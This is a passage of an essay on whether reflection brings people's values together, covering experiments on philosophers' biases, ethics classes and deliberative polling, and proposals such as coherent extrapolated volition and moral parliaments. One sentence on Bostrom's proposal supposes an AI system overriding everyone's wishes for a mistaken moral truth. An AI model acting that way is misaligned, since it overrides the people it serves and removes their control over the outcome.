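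Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of cases such as Push and Switch affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people. The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. One such principle is the doctrine of double effect, according to which harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reported that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases so that both would shift answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics did no better,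 at 62% and 29%.

This would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, because the principles people settle on could depend on which case they happened to read first. Reflection would then be path dependent, as it was for the person torn between loyalty and freedom.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 philosophers, nearly all with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

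When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same moral rating. When Push came first, 45% did. Sampling error aside, the order must have affected at least 21% of people, though it may not have affected the rest. The researchers found no sign that the order had less effect on philosophers who specialised in ethics, knew the cases well, or said they already had a stable opinion about them.

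Wording mattered even more. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them, while another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The researchers could also describe the same programmes by deaths, as 600 for certain or a three-in-four chance of 800. In the first such case they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description gave deaths, and 32% when it gave lives saved. So different wording would have changed the choice of roughly half of the philosophers, or more. The figures for everyone else were 83% and 43%.

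A possible defence is that people take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would be a good reason to choose the safe programme. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that this reading should have had the same influence whether people saw the wording first or second. But answers were closer to an even split in the second case, after people had seen a similar problem with the opposite wording.

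Reflection did change some judgements. Participants who had to reflect took about twice as long over the boxcar cases, and 39% of them rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But reflecting did not make them less susceptible to the order of the cases, which influenced both groups about equally.

The 2015 experiment didn't reproduce the effect on principles, however. Among philosophers, 59% of those who saw Switch first supported the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. Only 66 philosophers took part in conditions close to the original ones, so this result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it is a good reason not to rely on that finding.

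Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly better results for philosophers. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects. In one case, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but these will draw the shark towards a fisherman. Some participants read that the noises would result in the swimmers being saved, and others that they would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording made a clear difference only to laypeople's judgments. But describing the outcomes of a disaster as lives saved or lives lost still swayed the philosophers, and across all five cases their advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledged that the shark result would not be statistically significant if they corrected for having tested five effects.

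These experiments are weak evidence about what a philosopher would conclude after a year's work on one question. Someone who knows about order effects can go through the cases in both orders and distrust any answer that changes. But she has to take such precautions deliberately, since neither expertise nor an extra minute of thought seems to replace them. The ruler in the argument depends on his advisers for similar precautions, because somebody has to decide which arguments he hears first.

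### Can an argument change what people do?

People sometimes respond to the quality of an argument. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), the psychologists Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene told participants about a brother and sister who secretly have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Some participants read a weak defence, that the siblings had added to the love in the world. Others read a stronger one, that disgust at incest exists to protect against inbreeding, a danger that contraception removes.

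Participants who had to answer immediately disapproved about equally whichever defence they read. Those who had to wait two minutes were more accepting if they had read the stronger defence. In another experiment in the paper, people who first worked through puzzles with tempting wrong answers were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several.

The optimists' case depends on reflection working this way, by making people more sensitive to good reasons. But each of these experiments had fewer than 200 participants and measured only what people said a few minutes later.

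#### How ethicists behave

If moral reflection improves conduct, ethicists might behave better than other philosophers, because they do it for a living. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared the two groups on 17 measures in *The Behavior of Ethicists*. They counted missing library books, listened for people talking during conference presentations, looked up voting records and sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. Overall, ethicists fell short of the expected standard in 20.8% of the observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. If the observations are representative, the true difference is probably between 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour and 0.8 percentage points against them.

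Ethicists had stricter opinions about eating meat than other professors did. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They found that 60% of the ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy. The 41-point difference in opinion between ethicists and professors outside philosophy shrank to 8 points in what they ate, and that smaller difference might be due to chance.

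This doesn't prove that the ethicists were hypocrites, because the 37% who ate meat could all have been among the 40% who didn't think that was bad. A better test is whether people with stricter opinions behave more strictly. On a scale where 0 means no connection between opinion and conduct and 1 means a perfect one, ethicists scored 0.20, other philosophers 0.24 and professors in other fields 0.16. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

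Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, treat their results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning can substantially change people. The challenge is fair, but the results have other possible explanations. Many ethicists work on abstract questions and may never think about their own conduct at work. Perhaps some took up ethics because they found it hard to be good, and would have behaved worse without it. The measures also mostly cover small courtesies, such as clearing away a coffee cup at a conference, and these might not predict how someone would act in more serious situations, such as when ordered to obey a dictator.

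Later surveys of 417 professors in German-speaking countries and 368 in mainland China also found little difference in behavior on most issues. The main exception among the German speakers was that ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

#### An ethics class and its lunches

The best evidence that moral argument can change conduct also concerns meat. Before it appeared, there were very few studies on teaching ethics. In a draft review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior*, Schwitzgebel found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect.

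In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a video and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined what the students bought on campus. According to Scientific American, the students didn't know their purchases were being studied, so they had no reason to avoid meat just to please their teachers.

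Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) reported early results for 476 students whose purchases they could trace. Before the discussions, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat, both for students who would study the ethics of eating meat and for the others. The figure then fell to 45% for the first group and stayed at 52% for the second. In a survey, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. A later blog post, *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021), gives a smaller fall in meat purchases, from 28% to 25%, probably because it also counts cheap items such as drinks.

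In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Half also saw footage of factory farms. The share who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37% to 54%, and the footage made no detectable difference. The researchers had purchase records for only 113 of the students, and among those, meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases. Meat purchases didn't change in a comparison group that hadn't taken the classes, but the researchers hadn't assigned students to the two groups at random.

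It isn't clear that the argument itself changed the students' behavior. Students could pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a summary of the follow-up, reports that the share ranged from none in some discussion groups to 81% in another. It also reports that teaching assistants suspected social pressure. Everyone had read the same argument, so much of that variation probably came from the teachers and classmates.

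Meat may also be a subject on which it is unusually easy to change people's minds. The researchers chose it partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable. A student who had never thought much about her lunch could change it easily, whereas a ruler who has spent his life planning monuments would have to give up something he loves.

Andrew Jalil and colleagues reported in 2020 that students who heard a 50-minute talk about meat, climate change and health bought less meat afterwards, and they later found that the change lasted three years. But the talk mainly gave students facts they could use to pursue aims they already had, such as staying healthy, so the result is weaker evidence that reflection changes what people ultimately care about.

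### Does discussion bring people together?

In the meat experiments, everyone heard a case for the same conclusion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, which tests what happens when people hear several sides. Researchers survey a broadly representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials and have them talk in small groups with a moderator. The participants also question experts who disagree with each other, and then take the survey again.

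The best-known American example is "America in One Room". In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from around the country spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions before and after the weekend but didn't join the discussions. Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn reported the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021).

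Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had most divided them, and came to dislike each other less. For example, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live legally in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for some expensive programmes, such as a government bond for every newborn child, also fell sharply.

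*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reports that the participants still differed from the control group a year later, both in how they intended to vote and in whether they voted. The researchers attributed this to greater civic engagement. A weekend of discussion can apparently make people more active citizens for a year, but even if they stay active, their opinions on immigration might return to what they were before.

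The changes were large for one weekend. But the participants were discussing policies, and people with different final values can agree on a policy. A Republican who learned how long legal immigration takes could change his mind about deportation without caring more about immigrants. The organisers also chose the briefing materials and the rules, and the participants had agreed to spend several days talking politics with strangers.

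Discussion can also drive groups apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie described small groups in Colorado that discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Each group contained people from only one city, either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. After talking, members of each group agreed more with one another, and the two cities' views were further apart than before.

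People's views often shift toward those of the people they talk with. If they shift toward the group's average opinion, a group of eight socialists and two libertarians will reach different views from a group with those numbers reversed, even if both hear the same arguments. A ruler who chooses advisers who share his views is in a position similar to that of the Boulder groups, and he may become more certain of his values the more he discusses them.

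### Is history evidence of moral progress?

Societies have argued about some moral questions for far longer than any experiment could last. Slavery was legal and respectable in much of the world for most of recorded history, and today no government openly defends it. Almost no country let women vote in national elections in 1890, and nearly every country that holds them does now. Forethought notes that most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

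Some philosophers think reasoning brought about much of this change. Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that people evolved to care about their relatives and their group, but reasoning about ethics leads them to care about others too. Someone who defends her conduct to her neighbours has to give reasons they can accept, such as that her interests count no more than theirs. She may then find it hard to explain why the same reasons shouldn't apply to foreigners, or to animals.

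In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Michael Huemer used the historical trend as evidence for moral realism. He pointed out that over several centuries, attitudes to slavery, torture, conquest, women and democracy had all become more liberal in many parts of the world. If each change had a separate explanation, it would be a coincidence that they all went the same way. Huemer thought the best explanation was that people were gradually discovering moral truths.

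The campaign against the slave trade fits this account fairly well. Around 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the trade in 1792, and most of them had nothing to gain from ending it. Swiss men also voted to give up a privilege. About two-thirds of those who voted in 1959 opposed letting women vote in national elections, but in 1971 about two-thirds supported it.

#### Judging the past by the present

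We approve of these changes, but we are also products of them. Forethought points out that past values were bound to move towards modern values, since modern values are where they ended up. The random-walk model shows how misleading this can be. Without any pull, someone's values will typically have been √400, or 20, units away from her present ones 400 steps ago, 10 units away 100 steps ago, and 5 units away 25 steps ago. Looking back, she will see her values getting closer to what she now believes is right, although every step was random.

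Huemer's argument partly avoids this problem, because the changes he described kept going in one direction on many issues at once, which a random walk would be unlikely to produce. Something has probably been pushing people's values that way, but it might have nothing to do with moral truth.

People with other values may also see less progress. Forethought gives the example of a total utilitarian, who might count the move to small families as an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each on average, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year, which looks like terrible regress to anyone who cares much about animals.

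#### Pressure and money

Countries also change their values because other countries make them do so. Many abolished slavery under British pressure, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. The Swiss campaigners had arguments, but even the Swiss vote has a partly external explanation. In the late 1960s, the Swiss government proposed to join the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception that would let it keep denying women the vote. The resulting protests embarrassed the government and helped to bring about the second referendum.

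Economic interests may explain other changes. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when the Caribbean plantations were losing their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up something valuable, and moral conviction becomes a much better explanation. Even a correct explanation of Britain's change wouldn't explain why most other countries also turned against slavery.

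Forethought also suggests that the liberal trend could be a single development that might have gone differently. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. People in those worlds could also write histories of moral progress. If liberal values spread because they make industrial economies richer, those values may lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value.

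#### Are the world's values converging?

The World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981, gives some support to the economic explanation. Forethought summarises its findings as two broad shifts in countries that industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy. People's values become less traditional and more secular, and people care less about survival and more about expressing themselves. If every country developed in this way, the world's values might converge.

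Values have so far diverged between countries. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Values about tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the period. But geographic closeness became a stronger predictor of similar values over time, which suggests that values were converging within regions while the regions moved apart.

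Both findings can be true. If acceptance of divorce rises from 40% to 80% in one country and from 10% to 20% in another, both have become more liberal, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 60. An optimist can say the second country is following the first and will catch up when it gets richer. The growing importance of geography counts somewhat against this, because it suggests people are also copying their neighbours. The surveys record what people value but not whether they reflected on it, so we can't use them to tell whether more reflection would close the gap.

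#### Victims who cannot campaign

Even if past moral progress was real, the process behind it may not work for the problems that remain. Forethought observes that women, workers and oppressed minorities argued, marched and went on strike for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can't campaign for themselves, and people who are never created can't object to being left out. Digital minds could be even harder to help, because their makers might design them to enjoy their servitude and never object to it.

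People have sometimes campaigned successfully for those who couldn't campaign for themselves. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and Sweden banned parents from hitting their children in 1979. The students who bought less meat after a philosophy class also acted on behalf of animals, but they cut their purchases by only a few percentage points. Over the last century, the number of animals in factory farms grew from none to tens of billions, even as philosophers wrote better and better arguments against treating animals cruelly.

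## What can be done if reflective people still disagree?

Animals and other victims who can't campaign for themselves depend on what powerful people value, and reflection may never lead those people to the same values. Several philosophers and AI researchers have looked for ways to reach a good outcome anyway. Some would act only on the wishes that people share after reflecting. Others would have people with different values vote, bargain or trade.

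### Acting on the wishes people share

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligent AI system should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act where those wishes agree. He called what a person would want under such conditions their "volition". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B.

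Four clauses of the definition describe how to improve people before consulting them. They would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster, which here includes thinking better. They would be more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI system would disregard his wish to kill. People would also have "grown up farther together". They develop by dealing with one another, so the system shouldn't consult the person you would become alone in a padded cell.

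The other clauses concern what to do with the results. Where people's future wishes depend on choices they haven't made yet, the system should leave their options open. Where wishes conflict, it should act only if enough of those wishes agree. It should count only the desires that a person would want it to count. It should interpret the whole instruction as people would wish, even if that means rewriting or replacing the procedure.

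Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as on how many people share them. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, confused wish of 60%. He gave no formula, but one could multiply the number of people by the strength of their wish and by how settled it is. Sixty people with an unsettled wish of strength 1 would count for 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30. Ten people with a settled, opposing wish of strength 4 would count for 10 × 4 × 1 = 40.

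He also wanted it to be easier to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. The system shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have.

#### Three people and a galaxy

Suppose the system extrapolates the landowner, the monk and the general. At first, only the general wants to cure a painful hereditary disease. The landowner thinks the cure would ruin him, and the monk thinks pain brings people closer to God. With better information, the landowner sees that the cure would cost him nothing. After imagined years among the sick, the monk decides that this pain only makes them despair. All three now firmly want the cure, so the system provides it.

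They still disagree about what to do with an empty galaxy. The landowner would fill it with gardens, the general would build monuments to fallen soldiers, and the monk would leave it as God made it. Since no wish has much more support than the others, the system leaves the question open. The general would also like to stage wars there between conscious soldiers. He is half ashamed of this and the other two are horrified, so the system forbids it.

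This seems sensible, but it favors the monk, who wanted the galaxy left untouched. If the three never agree, he gets that outcome without persuading anyone.

How much people need to agree depends partly on how much there is to share. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) gives the example of two people who each want an apple. They may come into conflict if there is only one apple, but not if there are two. Similarly, if there were three galaxies, the landowner, the monk and the general could take one each, as long as each was content with that.

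#### A procedure for choosing a procedure

Yudkowsky meant his procedure to be temporary. It would find out what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI system or no such system at all. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely instead of guessing. Before he finished the essay, he had begun to doubt his rules about agreement, because a rule requiring compromise is hard to replace if people have to compromise on how to replace it.

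He considered giving each person her own extrapolated wish instead, but rejected this as a starting point. Humanity could later choose to separate everyone's wishes, whereas a system that began with separate wishes would have no way to revise the rules for how they interact. It would also have to extrapolate a six-month-old baby from the baby's own mind, which contains no wish to become an adult.

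Yudkowsky wanted to include everybody partly so that rival groups would have less reason to fight over the first system. He asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building one and feared getting it wrong. He would tell them not to trust their present opinions or leave out their enemies, so he thought he should follow this advice himself.

Even so, a few programmers would have to choose the first version of the procedure. Yudkowsky accepted that different versions might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and didn't mind as long as the resulting world was a nice place to live. The circularity of idealisation arises here too, but now one team's choice would affect everyone.

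### Asking for what is right

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered telling an AI system to do what is morally right and relying on its greater intelligence to find out what that is. The system's makers wouldn't have to decide how much agreement is enough, and the plan could succeed even if the wishes people shared after reflection were immoral.

If moral realism is true, the right act might be to turn all matter into pleasure, as in Häggström's example. Bostrom suggested that even someone who accepted this might want to keep the Milky Way for humans, since about a hundred billion other galaxies would be left for pleasure. A system that did only what was right would not make even this small exception.

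If moral realism is false, there may be no right act for the system to find. It might do nothing, or settle on some arbitrary meaning of "right". Its makers could tell it to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes in that case, much as the AI rulers that Bentham's Bulldog describes would fall back on a compromise. But the system would then have to judge whether realism is true, and if it wrongly decided that it is, it might override everyone's wishes for the sake of a moral truth that doesn't exist.

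Under Bostrom's milder proposal, the system would choose, among the morally permissible options, one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. People's wishes would decide between gardens and monuments if morality permits both, but the general's wish to stage wars wouldn't count if morality forbids it. Humans could then probably keep the Milky Way, unless morality permits only the best possible act, in which case the two proposals would have the same result.

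This version also has trouble if moral realism is false. One could say that every act is then permissible, and people's wishes alone decide what the system does, or that no act is permissible, and the system can't do anything. Under Bostrom's wording, the system would shut down. That would be safe in itself, but people would lose whatever good the system could have done, and somebody less careful might build the next one.

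### Does humanity have a hidden goal?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies contain disagreements no argument will remove, and hold together because people have laws, manners and other ways of settling conflicts. Two neighbours with different religions can share a street for decades if they agree about noise and parking. They reject the view, which they associate with Yudkowsky, that a society has one deep goal that everyone's better self would endorse, and that disagreements are ultimately misunderstandings. Searching for such a goal might even do harm, if it leads one group to impose its values on the rest.

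This is only partly fair to Yudkowsky, who thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find. His system would also hold back where people's wishes conflict. But if Leibo and colleagues are right about how deep disagreement goes, it would hold back most of the time. They acknowledge a weakness in their own approach, which is that social norms can also keep bad behaviour in place. Slave-owning societies, for example, had elaborate ways of settling disputes among free people while keeping others enslaved.

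Two proposals from 2026 would replace extrapolation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI systems to be as competent as possible within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these limits, the systems could adapt to different cultures, for example in advice on how much people owe their elderly parents. They point out that under Yudkowsky's proposal, even honesty depends on what people would want. If a system predicted that idealised humans would approve of kindly lies, it would tell such lies, whereas the fixed limits rule them out whatever anyone would want.

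Kazeev and Phan also cite evidence that popular values can be harmful. In one survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable. This is a good reason not to copy people's present values, but a weaker reason to reject extrapolation, which is meant to correct those values.

The floor would probably make AI advisers more trustworthy, and people can check accuracy and honesty today, unlike a prediction about idealised humanity. But it does little to settle final values. Kazeev and Phan defend it by arguing that truth, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any set of goals, so they would also help the general build his monuments. They also accept that a law can be predictable and still unjust.

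In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people flourish without imposing one ideal of the good life. Users and communities would choose the aims, and many separate institutions would oversee the systems. A father who wants to be more patient could ask a system to hold him to that goal, while his neighbour might prefer one that just follows instructions. This approach suits questions that people can answer separately, but it doesn't settle what the landowner, the monk and the general should do with a galaxy they share.

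### A parliament of moral theories

People who share something and still disagree need a way to compromise. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes one for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Bostrom (2009) had earlier sketched the idea, calling it "a kind of metaphor".

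In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives a 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to the view that pigs matter too but clams hardly do, 10% to the view that all animals matter, and 20% to an absolute ban on eating pork. If she followed her most probable theory, she would order the pie, which she would enjoy most. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the clams, which have a 50% chance. But the human-welfare delegates object only weakly to the curry, because she would enjoy it only a little less, while the others strongly object to the pie and some of them to the clams. Newberry and Ord think her delegates would probably settle on the curry.

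Kira could instead weight each theory by both its probability and how much is at stake according to it, then choose the dish with the best total. But philosophers don't agree on how to compare stakes between theories. And if killing an insect is as bad as killing a person according to one theory, that theory could dominate her decisions even if she thought it almost certainly false. In a parliament, a theory with 1% of the delegates has 1% of the votes, however high its stakes.

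#### A divided house

Bentham's Bulldog applies the idea to a whole society. He imagines that after ideal reflection, 50% of people would be total utilitarians, 30% would hold a person-affecting view and 20% would be critical-level theorists. On a typical person-affecting view, it is good to make people happy but not to create happy people, whereas critical-level theorists welcome new lives that are good enough. Suppose that the three parties score four possible futures like this, with 100 for their favourite:

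| Future | Total utilitarians (50%) | Person-affecting theorists (30%) | Critical-level theorists (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast numbers of people with lives barely worth living | 100 | 0 | −50 |
| Everything for people who already exist | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fewer new people, with superb lives | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Existing people keep the Milky Way, and many new people live very well elsewhere | 70 | 95 | 80 |

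If the future with the most votes wins and nobody bargains, the utilitarians get their favourite and the other parties get 0 and −50. The other parties could unite, but they would only tie. If the utilitarians had 51% of the votes, they would win whatever the other parties did.

Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If every party votes for its favourite, the utilitarians can expect

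0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 40 = 58.

The person-affecting theorists can expect 30 and the critical-level theorists −5. All three would do better with the compromise in the last row, so even the largest party has a reason to bargain.

They need a binding agreement, though. If the others are going to vote for the compromise anyway, the utilitarians can vote for their own favourite and expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85 instead of 70. The other parties have the same incentive, and if they all act on it, they are back to the lottery.

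The lottery might also pick something that almost everybody hates. Newberry and Ord avoid this by letting the imaginary delegates believe there will be a lottery, and then choosing whichever option gets the most votes. This works when one person is imagining the delegates, but real voters would realize there was no lottery, and a majority would then stop compromising.

Several compromises may be better for everyone than the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat the parliament as a problem in bargaining theory. A standard solution, based on the work of the mathematician John Nash, looks at how much each party gains compared with having no deal. If T, P and C are the three parties' scores, in the order of the table, it chooses the option that maximises

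(T − 58)^0.5 × (P − 30)^0.3 × (C + 5)^0.2.

The compromise in the table scores about 29. A version with more people and slightly less good lives, worth 85, 90 and 40 to the three parties, scores about 38, so they should choose that one. But if the utilitarians could impose their preferred outcome whenever talks failed, they would gain nothing from any deal and so wouldn't agree to one.

The scores in the table may also be too high. Bentham's Bulldog points out that if creating huge numbers of barely happy people produces by far the most welfare from the same resources, utilitarians might give the critical-level theorists' ideal a score of only about 1. They would then reject the compromise too, since its people also live well. The parties would do better to divide the galaxies between them.

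A parliament can also have inconsistent preferences. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three options in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Someone who consulted this parliament one choice at a time could keep switching among the three options, like Omohundro's driver. Newberry and Ord note that deciding many questions together helps, because delegates can then give way on matters they care little about in return for getting their way on others. A single vote on everything would remove the problem, but nobody could work out what the delegates would choose.

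### Trading across moral views

People who control separate resources can also make deals without a parliament. *Moral Trade* (2015), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes exchanges after which people with different moral views each think the world is better. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops dropping litter in return. Each has to trust that the other will keep the bargain and wasn't going to make the change anyway. Forethought expects superintelligent AI systems to make such deals much easier by finding them and making contracts that nobody can break.

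Suppose that hedonists and people who care only about wisdom each control half of the galaxies. If each group uses its half for its own ideal, each gets 50% of what it wants. But they could fill all the galaxies with beings who are both very happy and very wise. If each group thinks this is 90% as good as its own ideal use of the same resources, both get 90%. Forethought calls something that both groups value in this way a hybrid good. When the groups have equal shares, both do better by creating a hybrid good than by splitting up, as long as each values it at more than half of its own ideal.

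A small minority can gain even more. Suppose the wisdom group controls 95% of the galaxies and the hedonists 5%. They agree to use 60% of all the galaxies for wisdom alone and 40% for the hybrid. The wisdom group then gets

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96,

which is slightly better than the 95% it would have had. The hedonists get 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of what they want, instead of 5%.

Groups can also trade because they want different parts of the universe. Most people might be satisfied with a flourishing human civilisation in the Milky Way, while a few total utilitarians want as many galaxies as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the rest, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can make similar trades when they differ in patience or in willingness to take risks.

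Trade does much less for people who want incompatible things from every unit of the same resource. If the two utilitarians who disagree about which pleasures are best each regard the other's galaxies as almost worthless, no hybrid would be good for both, and one can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. With equal shares, each is stuck at about 50% of the value they would get from having all the galaxies.

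People with similar views can therefore be worse trading partners than people with very different ones. Forethought imagines two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Nobody can do both kinds of worship at once, so each probably has more to gain from trading with an environmentalist than with the other.

This is a serious limit, because people who become extremely rich may spend most of their wealth on wants that never run out. If the correct moral view also calls for ever more resources, its supporters will compete with everyone who wants endless monuments or bliss for themselves. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with such wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were altruistic in the relevant way, altruists would still be only 1% of that group, and they might disagree with one another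 about what is good.

### When threats outweigh trade

If people can gain by bargaining, they can also gain by making threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. In Forethought's view, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there, which isn't true of an ordinary trade.

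Say that Bob controls 50 galaxies and Alice demands 30. He thinks the suffering would be as bad as losing 100 galaxies, and that she would carry out the threat with probability p. Considering only this one demand, he should pay if

100p > 30,

which means if p is above 0.3. If he thought the suffering ten times as bad, he should pay even if p were only just above 0.03. So the more someone cares about others, the easier she is to extort. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats themselves, and they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

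Bob might commit never to pay, so that Alice would gain nothing by threatening him. But Alice might already have committed to carrying out the threat if he refuses. If neither learns of the other's commitment in time, the animals suffer, although both of them would have preferred another outcome.

Even rare threats can do more harm than trade does good. In the example of bliss and wisdom, trade raised each group's result from 50% to 90%. Let f be the fraction of all resources that people use to carry out threats, and suppose that each unit used this way is k times as bad as its ideal use would have been good. The result is then

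0.9(1 − f) − kf,

which is less than 0.5 when f is greater than 0.4/(k + 0.9). If k is 1, people have to use about 21% of all resources on threats before the groups would have been better off never dealing with each other. If k is 10, they need only 3.7%, and if k is 100, only 0.4%. Many people think that extreme suffering is much worse than extreme happiness is good, and some kinds of suffering may be cheap to produce.

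Forethought concludes that if people can prevent such threats, compromise and trade could lead to a mostly great future on every moral view it considers except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. If people use even a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats, the outlook is much worse. A mostly great future then seems likely only if there is a limit to how good things can get, good things can make up for bad ones, and bad things don't weigh much more heavily than good ones.

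A law against threats is the obvious remedy, but Forethought isn't sure every group would accept one or that it would last. Groups that expect to gain from threats have a reason to reject it. Judges would also need to distinguish a threat from an ordinary refusal to help, which depends on what someone would have done with nobody to bargain with. Researchers have published little about the problem, partly because they fear that reading about threats could make people more likely to use them.

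### How much reflection and shared power do these remedies need?

These remedies don't require everyone to have the same values, but they do require at least a few people who have reflected well and have something to bargain with. Forethought's case for trade assumes that people with at least a millionth of all power reach the correct moral view and want to act on it. That requirement is easy to meet if power is widely shared, since a millionth of today's population is about 8,000 people, but hard to meet if a dozen people control everything. Even if one person in a hundred held the right view, the chance that a dozen rulers picked at random would include such a person is only about 11%.

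A ruler without rivals doesn't need to trade with anyone. He could consult an imagined moral parliament, whose delegates represent the moral views he finds plausible, but this could change his decision only if he has some doubt about his values. If he is certain that monuments matter most, all the delegates will vote for monuments. He could also have an AI system extrapolate everyone's wishes, but he would have a reason to do so only if he cared what other people want or worried that he was wrong.

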